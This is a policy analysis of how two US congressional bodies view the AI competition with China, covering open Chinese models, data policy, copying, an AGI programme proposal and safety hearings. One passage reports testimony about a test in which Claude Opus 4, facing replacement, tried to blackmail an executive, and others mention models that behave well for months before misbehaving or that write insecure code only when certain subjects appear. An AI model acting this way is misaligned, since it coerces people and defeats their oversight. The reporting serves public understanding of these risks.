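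Luong reports some contrary evidence herself. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". American models drew 93% of visits to large language model websites in August 2025, even as Chinese models overtook them in downloads. Luong also repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* applies an 80% figure only to developers who build with open models, a smaller group.

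### Data as an economic asset

The physical loop depends on companies collecting and sharing useful data, and the commission spent much of 2026 examining how China encourages this. It held a hearing on 30 April, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), and in August its staff published *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). Since 2020, China has treated data as a factor of production, like land or labour. Its government-run exchanges let companies sell datasets, and accounting rules in force since January 2024 let them record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which they can then use as collateral for a loan. American rules treat the cost of generating data internally as an expense.

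The staff say China wants industrial and operational data that AI developers cannot scrape from the web. The results so far are modest. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded data worth 3.8 billion renminbi (about $560 million), and the staff think some did so to make their finances look stronger. Official exchanges handled or registered about 20% of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021, but many private companies are still reluctant to take part.

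Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, called a national data strategy its "number one recommendation", as Chen (2026) reported in *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage*. The 2026 annual report proposes a US data initiative to coordinate how the federal government manages its data and identifies valuable datasets. It would also stop data brokers from transferring sensitive personal data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even if the person consents.

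The commission has had trouble checking its understanding with Chinese developers. In late July Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years, but could not arrange many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policymaking and has little to gain from letting technology executives speak to it frankly. The Chinese news site Guancha reported both points in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

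### Copying, state support and strategy

The two explanations differ most over the role of copying. The joint report attributes much of China's apparent progress to copying, and theft was already a central theme of the select committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. Luong gives unauthorised distillation almost no role. She credits Chinese labs with advances in model design and training that are now standard across the industry, and thinks the shortage of chips pushed them to experiment. Her paper is not the commission's whole view, however, as the data chapter of its 2026 annual report is titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize".

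The two bodies largely agree about state support. The House committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help developers survive heavy losses. Luong adds that some provinces have offered to halve cloud providers' electricity bills. But she notes that data centres in those regions were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, so not all of this money has produced useful computing.

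Both also see open release as a way for China to spread its technology, but they disagree about how deliberate it is. The House committees call it a strategy to create dependence. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Luong leaves open whether China preferred this approach or adapted to a lack of chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* leans towards adaptation and attributes China's constraints largely to US export controls. If that is right, the controls that members of both bodies support have helped produce the cheap open models that now worry them.

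These explanations can each be partly true. A lab might distill an American model, publish the result and benefit from what other developers build on it. But the explanations lead to different priorities. Blocking fraudulent accounts would slow Chinese labs if they depend on copying. It would do much less about models that are already public or about data from Chinese factories. To address the factory data, Luong suggests deploying AI faster in American industry.

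### What would change for American companies

The commission's 2026 report also proposes rules for Chinese open-weight models in the United States. According to Radio Free Asia, a model would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation for designated uses in critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data. The commission also wants clearer disclosure of where models come from.

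The joint report's approach is stricter for a power company that uses Qwen in a high-risk function. The company would have to stop, whereas under the commission's plan it could continue if the model passed an assessment. Similarly, a federal contractor would face a ban with narrow waivers under the joint report and a test under the commission's plan.

The commission's plan could be more demanding for Airbnb than the joint report's bans, which would not cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Airbnb's support conversations might count as sensitive personal data, in which case the commission's plan would require the company to obtain and renew an authorisation for its Qwen models. DoorDash could face the same process for several of its 25 model families, depending on what they do.

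Testing would let companies keep cheap models that prove safe, but the joint report's fifth finding makes testing harder. If a model writes insecure code only when a prompt mentions certain subjects, an assessor has to guess which subjects to try. A ban avoids that problem but also excludes harmless models. Neither approach works if a company does not know that a product contains a Chinese model, so both bodies want the model's origin disclosed.

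Beijing may also cut off American companies' access to new Chinese models. In a bulletin on 10 November, the commission noted that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. Weights that Airbnb or DoorDash had already downloaded would keep working, but the companies might have to get newer models from other developers.

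## Do the two bodies share one view of the AI competition, and how well does it stand up?

The commission and the select committee broadly agree about the AI competition. Both believe that leadership in AI will decide military and economic power, that Chinese AI companies act for the party-state, and that the United States must stay ahead and deny China the means to catch up. They differ most over artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission has recommended that Congress race to develop it, while members of the select committee have also asked whether anyone could control it.

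### The shared premises

Moolenaar opened a hearing on AI and authoritarian states on 25 June 2025 by saying that the "future balance of power may very well be determined by who leads in AI", and he spoke of "a new Cold War", according to the transcript, House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). That November the commission wrote that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commission was arguing for quantum computing there and mentioned AI only in passing. Schriver addressed AI more directly but made a more modest claim in USCC's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026), saying that the AI competition "carries real stakes for our security and our economy".

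On the second premise, the select committee goes further than the commission. The two Republican chairmen wrote in the foreword to their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that the developers behind the AI in American products increasingly "answer to Beijing". The commission usually writes about money and policy, and a government can subsidise an industry without running every company in it. The commission calls China's approach to data "state-directed commercialization" on its *Research* page, and it wrote in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) that Chinese leaders "funnel state resources into high-tech manufacturing".

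The two bodies come closest to each other on the third premise. At the hearing, Moolenaar called for "airtight export controls" and said that the United States "must lead" the development of AI. The commission had already urged Congress in 2024 to fund "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and in 2025 it proposed a "policy of denial" for many exports.

### The 2024 call for an AGI programme

The AGI proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's report of 19 November 2024. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in MeriTalk), a reference to the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. It wanted Congress to fund the programme and the Pentagon to give it priority, but it gave no specific investment strategy, as Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

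The commission defined AGI both as AI that at least equals humans and as AI that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme might meet the first standard years before the second, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the programme had succeeded.

The evidence for a race to AGI was thin. The 2024 report runs to almost 800 pages but mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend the programme. It calls the two countries "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report gives no evidence for this. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its plan covered research, applications and an industry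 worth a trillion renminbi, and did not propose a rapid effort to build machines more intelligent than people.

Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, defended it on other grounds. He told Axios (2025) that Washington should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. This is an argument for precaution, so it doesn't need proof that China is racing. The release of DeepSeek's R1 two months after the report gave it some support. But the precaution might itself persuade Beijing to start the programme that the commission feared.

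Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way", but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His answer addresses who should have AGI if humans can control it, but not the danger that they can't.

The select committee does not appear to have adopted the commission's proposal, though some of its members have also compared AI to the Manhattan Project. At the June 2025 hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation. Neither mentioned the commission or asked for a federal AGI programme.

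Torres asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether the analogy was false. Clark thought it partly was, because private companies had built the most advanced AI and the government would be starting from a different place. He thought the original project had been right to keep the essential resources inside the United States. For AI, those resources are energy and chips.

### Is there one race?

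By 2026 the commission was describing the competition differently. In the press release for its glossary of AI terms, Schriver spoke of real stakes, and the commission ended by saying that the two countries were pursuing "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". It cited Luong's work on China's bet on open models and wide adoption.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 recommendation. A race to AGI ends when one side reaches it, and the winner might gain a lasting advantage. If leadership instead comes from using AI in factories, the competition continues indefinitely, and the United States could reach AGI first while losing ground in manufacturing. The two views are compatible only if AGI would be powerful enough to erase China's industrial lead, which the commission has never shown. The press release and staff paper don't withdraw the recommendation, but they suggest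 that the commission's thinking has changed.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* objects more broadly that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. If American policy is built around a single frontier, the United States could spend heavily on a contest that China has not entered and neglect the areas where China is competing.

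The select committee also heard a version of this argument at its June 2025 hearing, from Mark Beall, who helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He said the United States was in two races. The first is with China for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage. The second is towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and Beall described it as "humanity against time". He treated China as a rival only in the first race, since losing control of a superintelligence would hurt both countries.

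Both bodies' work on copying also weakens the idea that one country will win outright. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, told the hearing that China was "a fast follower" whose innovation draws on that of others. If he is right, faster American progress would speed up China's too, unless American companies protected their models far better than they have so far. The first premise is sound in a modest form, since AI clearly matters to military and economic power, and Chinese army units' efforts to get Nvidia's chips are evidence of this. The stronger claim that the leader in AI will set the terms for everyone else depends on the leader keeping its technology from rivals, and the select committee has spent two years documenting leaks.

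### What the select committee heard about AI itself

The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) advertised the June 2025 hearing as one about the "AI Arms Race", but much of the hearing was about the dangers of AI, whoever builds it. Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of an AI army that had "broken loose from human control". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to follow the laws that apply to people. He also said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until they knew it was safe. His position differs sharply from the commission's 2024 proposal, which made speed the goal.

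Clark's (2025) main point in *Testimony of Jack Clark* was that winning the race is "necessary but not sufficient". He described a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail the executive. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial, and said that models from every major developer behaved similarly when tested.

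Republicans also asked about this. Neal Dunn of Florida asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research, but added that nobody would learn of the same behaviour in a Chinese model unless someone looked for it. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months before misbehaving. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for this. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI that does its own research and development. Beall called that "the very clear red line", because such a system could build its own successors.

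Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, judged it the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quoted him and agreed that it was progress, but still found "way too much obsession with 'beat China'".

### Does race language weaken safety?

Critics fear that treating AI as a race makes every safety measure look like a delay. The June 2025 hearing gives them some evidence. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that safety and speed seemed to conflict and asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" and said he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over what might go wrong.

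Clark disagreed. He compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which helped sell cars, and said Anthropic had not seen a trade-off so far. Later in the hearing, Khanna asked him whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks. Clark replied that the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was too early to decide. His two answers are hard to reconcile. Safety may well help sell a product, but a mandatory test can still delay its release, and Anthropic would be among the companies facing such delays.

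Beall gave the critics a better reply, arguing that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, so Washington could adopt federal guardrails and still keep its lead if it also slowed China down. On this view, export controls give the United States time to be cautious, but the argument works only if someone uses the time that way. A company or a Congress that believes it is in a race can just as easily treat a longer lead as a reason to press on, and neither body has said how large a lead would justify slowing down.

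The objection about agreements is stronger. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva convention for military AI, because American rules would not bind China. Mahnken thought the world was "so far from that" and doubted that China was having any similar conversation about risk. That doubt was overstated, since a Communist Party document raised AI safety in July 2024 and Xi Jinping discussed AI as a global challenge with President Biden that November. But official statements are weak evidence of concern, and Clark told the hearing that DeepSeek's models had few safeguards beyond those that enforced party doctrine.

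Beall suggested a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing if uncontrollable AI seemed close, provided that each side could verify the other's actions. He also urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. Waiting until the danger is close may leave too little time to arrange verification, since training inspectors and developing monitoring methods takes years. The third premise should therefore add that neither a lead over China nor denying it chips makes an American AGI safe, though a lead is useful and denial may preserve one. Denying China chips also gives Beijing less reason to talk.

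Khanna's questions also show how he differs from Moolenaar. Moolenaar spent most of his time on chip tracking, export controls and lessons from the Cold War, while Khanna asked about mandatory testing and then about jobs for young graduates. Khanna's interests would count for more if Democrats controlled the House. The two men do agree on some things, since both parties' leaders on the committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive.

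### Beijing's view and the commission's visit

In 2025 China's foreign ministry accused the commission of ideological bias, said it had no credibility and called its report disinformation, as Guancha recounted. Guancha's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026) also describes the commission as "hawkish" and anti-China.

Schriver and Kuiken nevertheless took a bipartisan delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026. "We are not travelling to reset the relationship," Schriver said before leaving, according to Wu (2026), in *US party heads to China to examine national security implications of trade*. The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and business representatives, and AI was among the subjects. China's embassy in Washington welcomed the visit and hoped it would give the American side a more balanced picture.

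In USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), Kuiken called the delegation's failure to meet some leading technology companies "itself a data point," but it is ambiguous. Beijing may have told the companies to stay away, which would support the second premise. David Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, gave reporters a simpler explanation, which was that anything a company said could appear in the commission's annual report and help justify the next round of restrictions. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese site China Economic Net, also mentioned the failed meetings alongside the commission's calls for tighter export controls. A private company in any country might refuse to meet for those reasons without an order from its government.

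The second premise is strongest as a claim about Beijing's power over companies. Chinese law can compel them to hand over data, and Beijing's proposed export rules for frontier models would let it decide who abroad can use them. The premise is weaker as a description of what companies do every day, since the commission's own staff found that many private companies have avoided the state's data exchanges. An American agency choosing software may need to know only what Beijing could demand, but predicting what a Chinese lab will build next also requires knowing about its customers, costs and competitors.

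The Chinese foreign ministry has an obvious interest in discrediting the commission, but a more serious version of its complaint is that the mandates of both bodies lead them to focus on threats. The commission's 2026 report made 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia, and a finding that some Chinese practice is harmless rarely leads to a recommendation.

Defenders can answer that the two bodies' job is to find threats, and that other parts of government promote trade. Both bodies also hear from outsiders. Carson's *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement* records that Kyle Chan of Brookings testified at the select committee's hearing on AI theft in April 2026. Schriver said that the trip had tested the commission's analysis "against the ground truth" and that he welcomed his hosts' disagreement, though he did not say what the commission had got wrong. Li (2026)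 reported in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* that Kuiken pledged to seek a return at least once a year. These are reasons to take their evidence seriously, but the two bodies are still better guides to whether a risk exists than to how it compares with the benefits of trade or scientific exchange.

### Espionage and suspicion of Chinese Americans

The select committee returned to the subject of theft on 25 June 2026, at a hearing on economic espionage and Chinese influence in state and local government. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a "highly strategic, highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal American and other Western secrets. He said the campaign had helped drive China's economic and military rise.

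Some witnesses and lawmakers accepted that the United States had to check Chinese espionage, but argued that broad measures against students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent, or against private Chinese companies in general, would make the country less secure. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

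Supporters of the select committee can reply that its target is the party, as its full name shows, and that Shedd's evidence concerns an organised state campaign. But a rule aimed at a government can still burden people who merely share an ancestry with its citizens, and the arguments for chip controls and against fraudulent accounts do not require burdening them.

Broad suspicion would also work against the third premise. Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 hearing that 70% of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad. Moolenaar himself asked Clark, an immigrant, how the country could welcome innovators from authoritarian states while guarding against the risks. Clark suggested starting with skilled immigration in science and engineering, particularly at universities, where the students Yang wants to protect would arrive.
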